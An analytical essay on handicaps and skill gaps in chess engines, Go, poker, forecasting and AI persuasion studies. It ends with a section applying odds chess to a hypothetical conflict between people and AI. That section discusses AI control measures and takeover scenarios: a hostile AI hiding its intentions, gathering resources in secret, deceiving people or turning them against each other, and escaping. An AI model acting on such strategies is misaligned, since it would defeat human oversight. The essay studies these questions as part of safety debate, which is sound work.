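When most games are drawn, the score stays near 50% and the rating difference stays small, even if one player wins all the others. Muller's *Elo points gain from doubling time* gives the example of a player who draws 90% of games, wins 9.9% and loses 0.1%. That player wins 99 games for every loss but scores only 54.9%, which corresponds to a lead of 34 Elo points.

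Real matches come close to this. *Useful data* reports an older test in which Stockfish played itself, with eight minutes for one copy and one minute for the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost five. It won more than a hundred times as often as it lost, and its lead was 218 Elo points, or 73 per doubling of time.

Adam Hair, whom Laskos quotes in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, found that the gain per doubling falls much less if the calculation leaves out draws. Kaufman, whom Schröder quotes in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, said that when ratings are based only on wins and losses, the gain does not shrink at longer time controls and perhaps even grows.

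Strangmüller's results support Hair but not Kaufman. In the first match, the slower copy of Komodo won 7.7 games for each loss, equivalent to 355 Elo points if we ignore draws. In the last, it won 4.3 for each loss, or 254 points. The gain per doubling fell by 28% when draws are ignored and by 65% on the usual measure, which counts them. Draws therefore explain much of the decline, but the slower copy's advantage in decisive games also shrank.

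The better measure depends on the question. The ratio of wins to losses is more sensitive to small differences in skill between two copies. But greater skill earns a player very few extra points in a match if nine games in ten are drawn.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) found that AlphaZero's games also ended in draws more often at one minute a move than at one second, under each of several sets of chess rules. People may also have drawn more as their preparation improved. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) found that the share of draws in classical tournaments was roughly flat from 2015 to early 2020. A much stronger free version of Stockfish came out in September 2020, and in 36 of the next 38 months draws were more common than in any month before the pandemic. The pandemic makes it harder to establish whether the new version caused the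 increase.

### Why testers start from unbalanced openings

According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, top engines of similar strength now draw nearly 100% of their games from balanced openings, especially at longer time controls. Testers therefore choose openings that give one side a clear advantage, and have the engines play each one twice, swapping colours so that neither engine has an overall advantage.

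To see why this works, suppose a game is drawn unless one side ends up more than one pawn ahead. One engine gains an average of 0.2 pawns per game on its opponent, and random errors make this gain vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 pawns.

From a level start, the better engine wins 2.3% of games, loses 0.1% and draws the rest, for a lead of about 7 Elo points. If the opening instead puts White exactly one pawn ahead, on the border between a draw and a win, the better engine wins 69% of its games with White and draws the others. With Black, it draws 69% and loses the others. Its overall score is 59.6%, a lead of 67 Elo points. The lead is larger because the same small difference in skill decides many more games from this opening.

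The Stockfish matches show the same effect. In the one-minute games with equal time, 62% of the pairs of games were tied from balanced openings, compared with 15% from unbalanced ones. The developers compare versions using a rating based on how many pairs each side wins, and the choice of openings hardly affects it. On this rating, the gain per doubling of Stockfish 14's time fell by only 15% to 19% between the ten-second and one-minute games, while the ordinary Elo gain fell by 36% on unbalanced openings and by almost half on balanced ones.

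The organizers of the Top Chess Engine Championship also choose the openings for its 100-game final. In 2015 the finalists drew 89 games. In the season 27 final, Stockfish won 35 games, lost 18 and drew 47 (*Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). The engines were far stronger by then, so with similar openings they should have drawn more games. Stockfish won the final again in April 2026, beating a new challenger, Reckless, by 59 to 41 (Blass, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026).

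### How many levels of skill a game has room for

A larger or more difficult game leaves players more room to improve before they reach perfect play. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) measures this room by a game's depth, the length of the longest chain of players in which each scores at least 60% against the next. A score of 60% corresponds to 70 Elo points, so a game whose players span 700 points has room for about ten steps in the chain.

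They estimate a depth of at least 40 for Go, 16 for chess and eight for checkers. These figures are rough, rest partly on old estimates and are not all consistent. For Go on a 9-by-9 board, they convert a range of 2,200 points into a depth of 14, although their formula gives more than 30.

Their experiments with a fixed set of programs are more informative. In NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures, seven versions of a program used between 125 and 8,000 simulated games a move, a range of six doublings. The strongest version was 186 points above the weakest on a 5-by-5 board (31 per doubling) and 263 points above it on a 6-by-6 board (44 per doubling), so the same extra computation added more strength on the larger board.

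In Hex, the slope was the same on every board, but the gap between random and perfect play was wider on larger boards. Jones's fitted curve puts random play about 240 points below perfect play on the 3-by-3 board and 1,860 points below it on the 9-by-9 board, or about three 60% steps on the smaller board and 26 on the larger. Jones writes that each extra row adds 500 points, but his fitted curve gives 270, which agrees better with the 2,000 points he mentions for the largest board.

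A handicap can also change how many levels a game has. In Killall-Go, Black starts with several extra stones, and White wins by keeping any stone alive. Cauwet and colleagues tested 15 versions of a Go program on a 9-by-9 board, with 50 to 750 simulations a move. The versions spanned 349 points (about five steps) in ordinary Go but 1,382 points (about 20 steps) in Killall-Go with four handicap stones. The range is probably wider because four stones leave White on the border between survival and defeat, much as an unbalanced opening does in chess.

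The figure of 20 steps is fragile, though. Going from 500 to 550 simulations accounted for 417 of the 1,382 points, and several other increases added nothing. Cauwet and colleagues also got a different range when they added up the gaps between neighbouring versions than when they compared the strongest version directly with the weakest. They took this as further evidence that the Elo formula handles large gaps badly.

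The best handicap also depended on the players. Cauwet and colleagues had one player propose the number of stones and the other choose a side. That increased the range to 1,690 points, because the players could settle on a number that suited their level.

### When both sides can hold the draw

Many children learn to draw every game of tic-tac-toe, and no amount of computation can beat them once they have. Checkers is much harder to play perfectly, but it is also a draw with perfect play, as Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in 2007. A player who follows their solution will never lose from the normal starting position, even to a far more powerful computer.

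Nobody has solved chess. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* describes it as widely accepted that chess is a draw with perfect play, and the engines' results support this hypothesis. They don't prove it, because top engines can share a blind spot, as the leading Go programs do.

Once both sides can always hold the draw, more capability doesn't change the score between them. It can still greatly raise a player's score against a weaker opponent, even if that player already never loses. In tic-tac-toe, every opening move leads to a draw with perfect play. If the first player starts in the centre, four of the eight replies hold the draw, so an opponent who replies at random goes wrong half the time. If the first player starts in a corner, only one reply holds the draw, so the same opponent goes wrong seven times out of eight. A program that plays perfectly but has no model of its opponent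 has no basis for preferring the corner.

These facts make the rating of perfect play hard to define in a game with many draws. Suppose an engine draws a share d of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player's lead is then

400 × log₁₀((1 − d/2) / (d/2))

An engine that draws half its games against a perfect player and loses the rest is 191 Elo points below perfection. At a draw rate of 90% the gap is 35 points, and at 99% it is 3.5. Nobody has a perfect chess player against which to measure this draw rate.

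We can instead extrapolate from Strangmüller's eight doublings, which together added 766 points to Komodo's rating. If the gain per doubling kept shrinking at the rate of the last three, all further doublings together would add only about 230 points. At the average rate over all eight, they would add about 320. In a forum post from around that time, which duncan quotes in *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos guessed that doubling would stop helping at a rating of 3700 to 3800 on the CCRL list, a widely used ranking of engines. He thought Komodo would then draw every game against itself but still not be quite unbeatable.

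Such an estimate applies to one program with one way of evaluating positions, and engines have since become much better at evaluating them. It also depends on the rating list, because opponents, openings and speed all affect the numbers. On the Computer Chess Index (2026) list, Stockfish's January 2026 release is 521 points ahead of the 2016 version at the fastest time control but only 356 ahead at the slowest. The latest release, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost, according to the Stockfish announcement. Stockfish could evidently still improve, at least in the positions that its developers use for testing.

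### The most that a handicap can be

In Go, where the result is a number of points, the limit on a handicap follows from the definition of perfect play. Every position has a value, which is the margin that would result if both sides played perfectly from there. A player's best move leaves that value unchanged, and any other move lowers it for that player. No move can raise it. The stronger player's final margin is therefore

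margin = opponent's losses − own losses − handicap

where the losses are the points that each side gives away through imperfect moves. The game is even when the handicap equals the opponent's losses minus the stronger player's own. However capable the stronger player is, their own losses can't fall below zero, so they can recover only what the opponent gives away.

Suppose a person loses 40 points in an average game, and that a program improves in steps that each halve its own losses.

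| Program's own losses | Handicap at which the game is even | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 24 points | – |
| 8 points | 32 points | 8 points |
| 4 points | 36 points | 4 points |
| 2 points | 38 points | 2 points |
| 0 points | 40 points | 2 points |

The program might gain hundreds of Elo points at each of these steps in games against its earlier versions, but the handicap it can give the person still levels off at 40 points. That limit would be lower against a person who made fewer mistakes.

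Chess has only three possible results, so the limit works a little differently. A small handicap may leave the position a theoretical draw, while a missing queen makes it a loss. Even perfect play can't save a lost position unless the opponent makes a mistake that changes the theoretical result. For the stronger side to win, the opponent's mistakes must turn a winning position into a losing one, sometimes in a single blunder.

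The opponent's losses also depend on which positions arise, though the formula treats them as fixed. The stronger side has some control over those positions, as the Leela odds bots showed by setting traps. In the example, suppose the perfect program chooses complicated moves that give up three points a game but make the person lose another ten. The game is now even at a handicap of 47 points. Against a fallible opponent, the stronger side can therefore overcome a larger handicap than perfect play alone would allow. The upper limit is the largest possible difference between the points it makes the opponent lose and the points it gives up to do so, and this can differ between two opponents with the same rating.

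In an experiment from the forum discussion *13 years of computer chess*, two copies of Komodo 9.1 played each other. One started without two of its pawns but had six times as much thinking time. Over 500 games it finished 21 Elo points behind, so the extra time almost made up for the missing pawns. If each doubling of thinking time was worth about 144 points, as in Strangmüller's fastest match, the extra time was worth about 370 points and each pawn a little under 200, close to the older estimate for very strong players.

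The experimenter then changed a setting so that the faster copy placed a higher value on draws. The slower copy fell to 65 points behind, although neither side had gained any time or material. The gap narrowed once the experimenter set the slower copy to avoid draws.

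## Where chance enters: poker, forecasting and persuasion

In chess and Go, all the errors come from the players, so results become more predictable as play improves. Other tasks contain chance that no skill can remove. A poker player can't influence the shuffle, and events that a forecaster correctly rates at 70% will still fail to happen three times in ten. It may take thousands of results for the better player's advantage to become overwhelming, because it can be almost invisible in just one.

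### How a small edge adds up

Poker players count their winnings in big blinds, after the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Suppose the better of two players wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and that luck makes the result over 100 hands vary with a standard deviation of 90. Over N blocks of 100 hands, the average winnings grow in proportion to N. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of N, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The better player's chance of being ahead is therefore

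P = Φ(5N / (90√N)) = Φ(√N / 18)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its center.

| Hands played | Average winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance that the better player is ahead | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 90 | 52% | about 15 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 285 | 57% | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 | 71% | about 160 |
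| 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,850 | 96% | about 550 |

The skill gap is the same in every row, but the Elo lead ranges from almost nothing to a grandmaster's lead over a good club player. A player with half the edge needs four times as many hands to have the same chance of being ahead.

The fair handicap in chips is simpler. The match is even when the weaker player starts with a lead equal to the better player's average winnings over the match, which are 5 big blinds for 100 hands and 5,000 for 100,000. This head start is proportional to both the better player's edge and the number of hands, however much luck there is in each hand.

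### Libratus and Pluribus

The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em had to overcome this noise to prove they were better. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus for the two-player game. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four specialists and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt the same cards at two tables with the sides reversed, so if Libratus got a strong hand at one table, a human got it at the other. Brown and Sandholm reported the win's statistical significance as 99.98%, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 140 big blinds per 100 hands. With that much variation, Libratus would have had only about an 85% chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands.

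Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook in 2019, won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, close to the edge in the example. With a standard deviation of 90, the uncertainty in that result would have been about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, making it weak evidence. The researchers therefore used a statistical method that estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. This reduced the uncertainty to 2.5, as if they had played 13 times as many hands. Even then, the win was just under two standard deviations above zero.

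Both programs used strategies designed to be hard to exploit, like the random player's in rock-paper-scissors, rather than looking for the weaknesses of particular opponents. They won because the professionals made more mistakes.

### Irreducible error

Poker shows that a task can involve a lot of chance and still leave a lot of room to outperform the best people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some important tasks leave very little. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

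The prediction rests on two claims, both of which must be true. The first is that these tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that remains however good the forecaster or persuader is, because the outcome is partly random. The second is that trained people are already close to the limit this error sets. In poker the first claim holds, but the professionals turned out to be well short of the limit.

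For forecasts, the irreducible part has an exact definition. The Brier score of a forecast is the square of the gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the penalty for a wrong probability. For an event with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who says 50% averages 0.25, and one who is ten percentage points off averages 0.26.

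MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how many questions it takes for such a small difference to show. The weaker forecaster's score on each question varies by luck with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the penalty. The weaker forecaster therefore still has a 16% chance of being ahead of the perfect one after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay concludes that he probably got lucky when he won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, because he finished only 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had simply used bookmakers' odds.

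Luck matters even more in a large field. Simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) show that the winner of a big tournament is less likely than people expect to be one of its best forecasters. MacKay's numbers provide a possible explanation. If 500 people who are each off by ten percentage points, independently and at random, enter a 100-question tournament with one perfect forecaster, about 80 of them should finish ahead of that forecaster.

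Even where forecasts can't become much more accurate, a small gain in accuracy can be very valuable to someone who can use it often. Suppose a market offers even odds on events that happen 55% of the time. A forecaster who knows this has an expected Brier score of 0.2475, only 1% better than the market's 0.25. By a formula that MacKay gives, it would take about 1,600 questions to tell the two apart with 95% confidence. But if the forecaster bet 10% of their money on each event, the fraction that maximizes long-run growth, they would typically have about 150 times their starting money after 1,000 bets. Gains in real markets would be smaller, because large bets move the price and other traders copy a winning method.

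### AI systems against skilled forecasters

The comparison closest to the prediction comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that matched a team of its best human forecasters ("Pros") against a team of the best AI forecasters ("bots"). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, gives the results for four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. A negative score means the bots did worse.

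| Quarter | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The Pros won every quarter. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the Pros gave it. These results agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, but the latest is more than a year old. In May 2026 the Pros still led individual bots on Metaculus's continuous ranking, though the bots were improving steadily.

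A second comparison, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, on questions about the future. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, but the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

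The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

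Good Judgment's other objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market's own. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The two closest to being significantly better were Cassi's system, whose Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters, whose score was 0.017 better. When ForecastBench ran its own models without the price, they did little better than someone who answers 50% to every question.

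So the best AI system and the superforecasters are about 0.005 apart, on different questions, and the uncertainty in each figure is several times larger than that gap. We would see a gap this small if forecasting accuracy had a low ceiling, but also if one forecaster were overtaking the other. The superforecasters averaged 0.083 on their 57 market questions, compared with 0.100 for the market. If that lead is real, at least a sixth of the market's error was reducible, though nobody knows how much of the rest is.

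Elections, the example in the prediction, are an especially slow test. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports provisional Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket on 16 races. The report scored the probabilities from the day before the election. Where it gives both sides' probabilities for that day, they differ by at most 11 points. With differences that small, MacKay's formula implies that luck alone could easily produce the 0.015 gap between the scores. The races also weren't independent, since the superforecasters gained by being more confident in several Democrats who all won.

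### What winning the Metaculus Cup shows

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. AIs had improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* follows Metaculus bots through three earlier Cups, where they finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd, though Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that another AI, from the company Preseen, came third that spring.

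A placing doesn't show how large the winner's margin was, and there was less competition than the hundreds of entrants suggest. In each of the three earlier Cups, only 42 to 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and every entrant who finished ahead of the Metaculus bot was one of them. Entrants score more the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, so the Cup rewards answering every question early and updating often, which takes a person many hours and a bot very few. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about four months.

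Three AIs in the top five are better evidence of skill than one winner, because luck would have had to favour several entrants at once. But the three may share some of their luck if they use similar language models and make similar mistakes. Telling the Future, whose writer works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches but says that AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

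Betting profits raise the same problem. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the most extreme results among many traders are always partly due to luck.

Commentators have gone further than these results allow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI now equals or beats top human performance on standard questions, but not on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, where experts still thought the best superforecasters were ahead. The evidence supports near-parity between AI and skilled individuals on short-term questions. The prediction was that AI would not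 gain a meaningful lead over trained people, particularly teams with tools, and no comparison described here shows such a lead.

### Persuasion in conversation

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, because the experiments measured how much AI and people each achieved at the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

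The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champion debaters. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
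| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was above the AI's average.

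The researchers then handicapped the AI by holding it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With the handicap, the AI's lead over the coached champions fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The advantage seems to have come from the number of checkable claims the AI made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim added less than the last. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

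These results count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They accept that speed is an important human limitation, and the reason machines dominate chess, but consider it irrelevant in most areas. In persuasion, speed seems to account for the machines' whole lead. The results of the best human groups fell between about 7 and 10 points, which was closer to the limit of what a person can type than to the limit of what persuasion can do, though it could easily have been mistaken for the latter.

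The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but the data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about two to eleven, because the canvassers' effect is imprecisely estimated. The estimated difference of roughly 15 pence is much more precise.

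Most of these effects faded. When the researchers resurveyed participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An AI can hold any number of conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeating them would preserve the effect or add to it.

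None of the four experiments tests the prediction about self-interest. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and the most they could lose in the donation experiment was £1. The essay discusses an earlier test in which an AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, and points out that people often donate voluntarily. Someone who gives a pound to Save the Children may be glad to have done it. The prediction concerns requests that people have good reason to refuse, such as handing their savings to a stranger. A persuader who is better at getting donations may or may not be better at getting people to agree to such requests.

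## The argument from odds games to a conflict between people and AI

titotal played Stockfish to test an argument about AI. Robert Miles, who makes popular YouTube videos about AI safety, had compared people fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. As titotal tells it, Miles thought it was pointless to go into the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen.

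### The dispute step by step

Both sides agree on the first step. In an even game, a far stronger player almost always wins, and an observer can predict the winner without being able to predict a single move. Miles's comparison needs a further step, which is that greater ability would also decide a contest with an uneven start. titotal rejects that step with an argument of this form:

1. Some head start is large enough to beat a far more capable opponent.
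2. If people discover a hostile AI early, they will have a very large head start. They will have the world's armies, and the AI will still depend on them for electricity and computers.
3. The AI's greater intelligence therefore doesn't settle who would win.

titotal accepts that the experiment provides very little evidence about what advantage would be equivalent to an extra queen in a real conflict. Having 30% more people would certainly not be enough, because generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. titotal also suggests that people might defeat a hostile AI with the help of one that is less intelligent but easier to control.

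The first premise is hard to deny, since a lone king can't win at chess. Some readers thought it too obvious to need an experiment. In the discussion of titotal's post, another reader replied that the result could have been different, and that if Stockfish had kept winning despite an overwhelming disadvantage, there would have been more reason to worry.

The main disagreement is over whether people's head start would be larger than the one they needed to win. Nobody knows how large either would be. The second premise also makes the argument depend on early discovery, which several readers considered the hardest part.

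### What the Leela results changed

The odds bots showed that titotal had needed so little extra material to beat Stockfish because Stockfish plays badly when it gives odds. At queen odds, titotal won nine games out of ten against Stockfish. The Leela team estimated that its own bot had a performance rating of about 2000 at the same odds in slower games. Against that bot, titotal's expected score would be less than 1% if the estimate is on the FIDE scale, where titotal is rated about 1100, or about 9% if it is on the Lichess scale, where titotal's rapid rating is 1600.

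The handicap that would give titotal an even chance also changes. Against Stockfish it was two bishops, which the Leela team values at 7 points. Against Leela, titotal would need between 15 and 22 points, at the team's rate of 70 rating points per point of material. That rate is rough, and the higher figure extends it beyond the team's own list of handicaps. Still, the fair handicap seems to have at least doubled, even though Leela would be no more likely than Stockfish to beat an amateur in a game without a handicap.

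Readers of the forum LessWrong reviewed titotal's post a year later. One wrote that the odds bot had "severely undermined" the post's main result. Another agreed that the post was wrong but valued the discussion because people in it had correctly predicted that a bot like Leela was possible.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* uses the bots to question the common intuition that structural advantages usually outweigh differences in intelligence. It claims only that playing Leela adds some nuance to this intuition, and mentions that a friend of the author's understood the risk from AI better after a conversation about the bot. In chess, the history of the bots supports the claim, because even the people running them underestimated what they could do. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that there must be limits, "but we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were".

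The Go match was a surprise in the other direction. Some analysts expected Shin Jin-seo to need six stones, but he won with two. Intuitions about the value of a head start were therefore unreliable in both games, since people overrated the stronger side in Go and the weaker side in the other game. This is a reason to distrust confident estimates about a conflict between people and AI, which has never happened, whichever side those estimates favour.

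### Handicaps that people could impose on an AI

The same author also compares odds chess to AI control, a research programme that aims to get useful work from AIs that may be untrustworthy, under restrictions that would stop them from doing serious harm even if they tried. These restrictions work like missing pieces. An essay on control that the author quotes lists several disadvantages for the AI: it can do less reasoning in sequence than the people who test the safeguards, it knows less about the safeguards, and it gets little practice, because an AI caught in a failed attempt can't simply try again.

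The games give some evidence that keeping an AI from practicing would help people. titotal, Catecan and Shin all did better after playing the same engine many times, while the engines learned nothing from those games. The odds networks also needed hundreds of thousands of training games to learn how to beat people from a losing position. An AI could still learn about people in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much a lack of practice would weaken it.

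The author does not think odds chess can settle the argument about control, and mostly agrees with supporters of control on how likely AIs near human level are to escape. The author doubts control for two other reasons. First, telling good research from research that only looks good takes a great deal of human work, which limits how much people can gain from an AI they don't trust. Second, if the AI fails to solve the problem it is working on, its developers will probably keep making it smarter, even as it looks more able to escape. Neither problem can arise in a chess match, which has a clear winner and an opponent of fixed strength.

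### Where the more capable side has more options than in chess

Chess players see the whole board and cannot decline to start the game, whereas a hostile AI could hide. One of titotal's readers objected that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a capable AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. Another reader pointed out that a clever agent with few resources would normally cooperate, form alliances and gather strength in secret. A scenario in which it goes to war at a large disadvantage assumes that it has already made a mistake.

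Suppose people have a 30% chance of discovering the AI early, and that they win 90% of the time if they do and 5% of the time if they don't. Their overall chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 30.5%. A head start that made victory certain after early discovery would raise this to only 33.5%, while doubling the chance of early discovery would raise it to 56%. Handicap games can help estimate how often people would win after discovering the AI early, but not how likely they are to discover it early.

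In chess, material mostly dwindles, apart from the occasional pawn that becomes a queen, but in the world an agent can acquire more resources. Suppose people start with a thousand times the AI's resources, but the AI's resources grow 10% a month faster than theirs. The AI catches up after about six years, or about 12 if people start with a million times as much. When resources compound, a head start mainly delays the point at which the AI catches up, and people have to win before then.

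Speed also matters more when nobody has to wait for a turn. One reader imagined an AI making a thousand moves for each human one. In chess, that would be like playing a two-hour game with seven seconds on the clock. By the earlier estimate of 200 rating points for each tripling of time, the person would lose about 1,260 points. The true loss must be far larger, because no person can make 60 sensible moves in seven seconds.

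Counting people's resources as if one player held them all also overstates the head start. Chess pieces never refuse an order or change sides, but people can, and an AI could deceive them or bargain with some against others. One reader doubted that large numbers of people would act together against an AI. titotal accepts that secret information, new technology, defection and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side.

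Readers disagreed about how fragile human institutions are. One thought a determined enemy could bring them down quite easily, and gave the example of Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's plan to forge British banknotes. Another replied that a government could issue safer notes and use tax and bank records to restore people's savings. A third asked for a source for the first reader's claim that the Germans had held back from taking the plan further. The exchange suggests another difference from chess, since both sides in a real conflict can change the rules as they go.

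### How much the size of the game matters

Several readers argued from simpler games to harder ones. In tic-tac-toe, intelligence stops helping once a player knows how to draw. It helps more in chess, which has many more positions, and life has far more possible situations than chess. One reader compared people's skill at life to a four-year-old's skill in their third game of chess. Others concluded that even a small lead in intelligence would probably be decisive.

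The Hex experiments support only part of this argument. A larger board left more room between random and perfect play, but ten times as much computation added the same number of rating points on every board. More room allows a larger lead but doesn't necessarily make a small lead more valuable. The comparison with the four-year-old is a claim about how many mistakes people make. In Go, a perfect player could give a handicap no larger than the number of points the opponent loses through mistakes. If people made many large mistakes in a conflict with a very capable AI, the AI could overcome a large handicap.

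*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* observes that serious competitors at a game are far outside the normal range of skill, because competition rewards players who make fewer exploitable mistakes. Armies and security services have practised against one another for centuries, but never against a more capable AI.

In a 2025 interview, Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles makes a broader argument about room for improvement. He points out that large organizations can already do far more than any individual, so abilities well beyond one person's are clearly possible. He also thinks people are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed for a technological civilization. Culture develops much faster than brains evolve, so a civilization should appear soon after a species becomes capable of building one.

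That argument suggests that much more intelligent beings are possible, but it doesn't show how much each increase in intelligence would help in a conflict. In the interview, Miles expects that very capable systems that can solve a wide range of problems, including social ones, will probably get what they want. He also calls the danger "very escapable" if people act. His position there is therefore less absolute than the comparison titotal quotes, and it depends heavily on what people do before any conflict begins.

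### What helps the weaker side

An AI can't learn every fact by calculation. One of titotal's readers gave the example of the locations of military bunkers and nuclear submarines, which an AI can't deduce if nothing it can observe reveals them. New weapons may need tests that take months. Physical laws also set limits, and titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for the server farm at 800 km/h. The missile helps people only if they know which server farm to aim at and can still launch it.

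Chance also helps the weaker side. A reader argued that in an uncertain world, an advantage in intelligence improves results on average over many decisions and might not show in a single struggle. The same was true of the small edge in the poker example. But a long conflict involves many decisions, and the more there are, the less the weaker side can rely on luck.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that unpredictability limits how much superior information processing can help. They expect it to help most with tasks that people can judge soon after they are done, such as writing software or designing a bridge, and much less with plans that extend over years and involve many people. They compare this to weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple rules for a few days ahead and then gradually lose their advantage.

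Barak and Edelman's evidence includes Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees only about 0.85, though the executives earned three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on raw information processing, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

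The scores are weak evidence about AI because they cover only the human range, and because people become executives for many reasons besides ability, such as ambition and contacts. A reader also questioned the division between kinds of work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Another reader pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, so showing that most such plans fail isn't enough.

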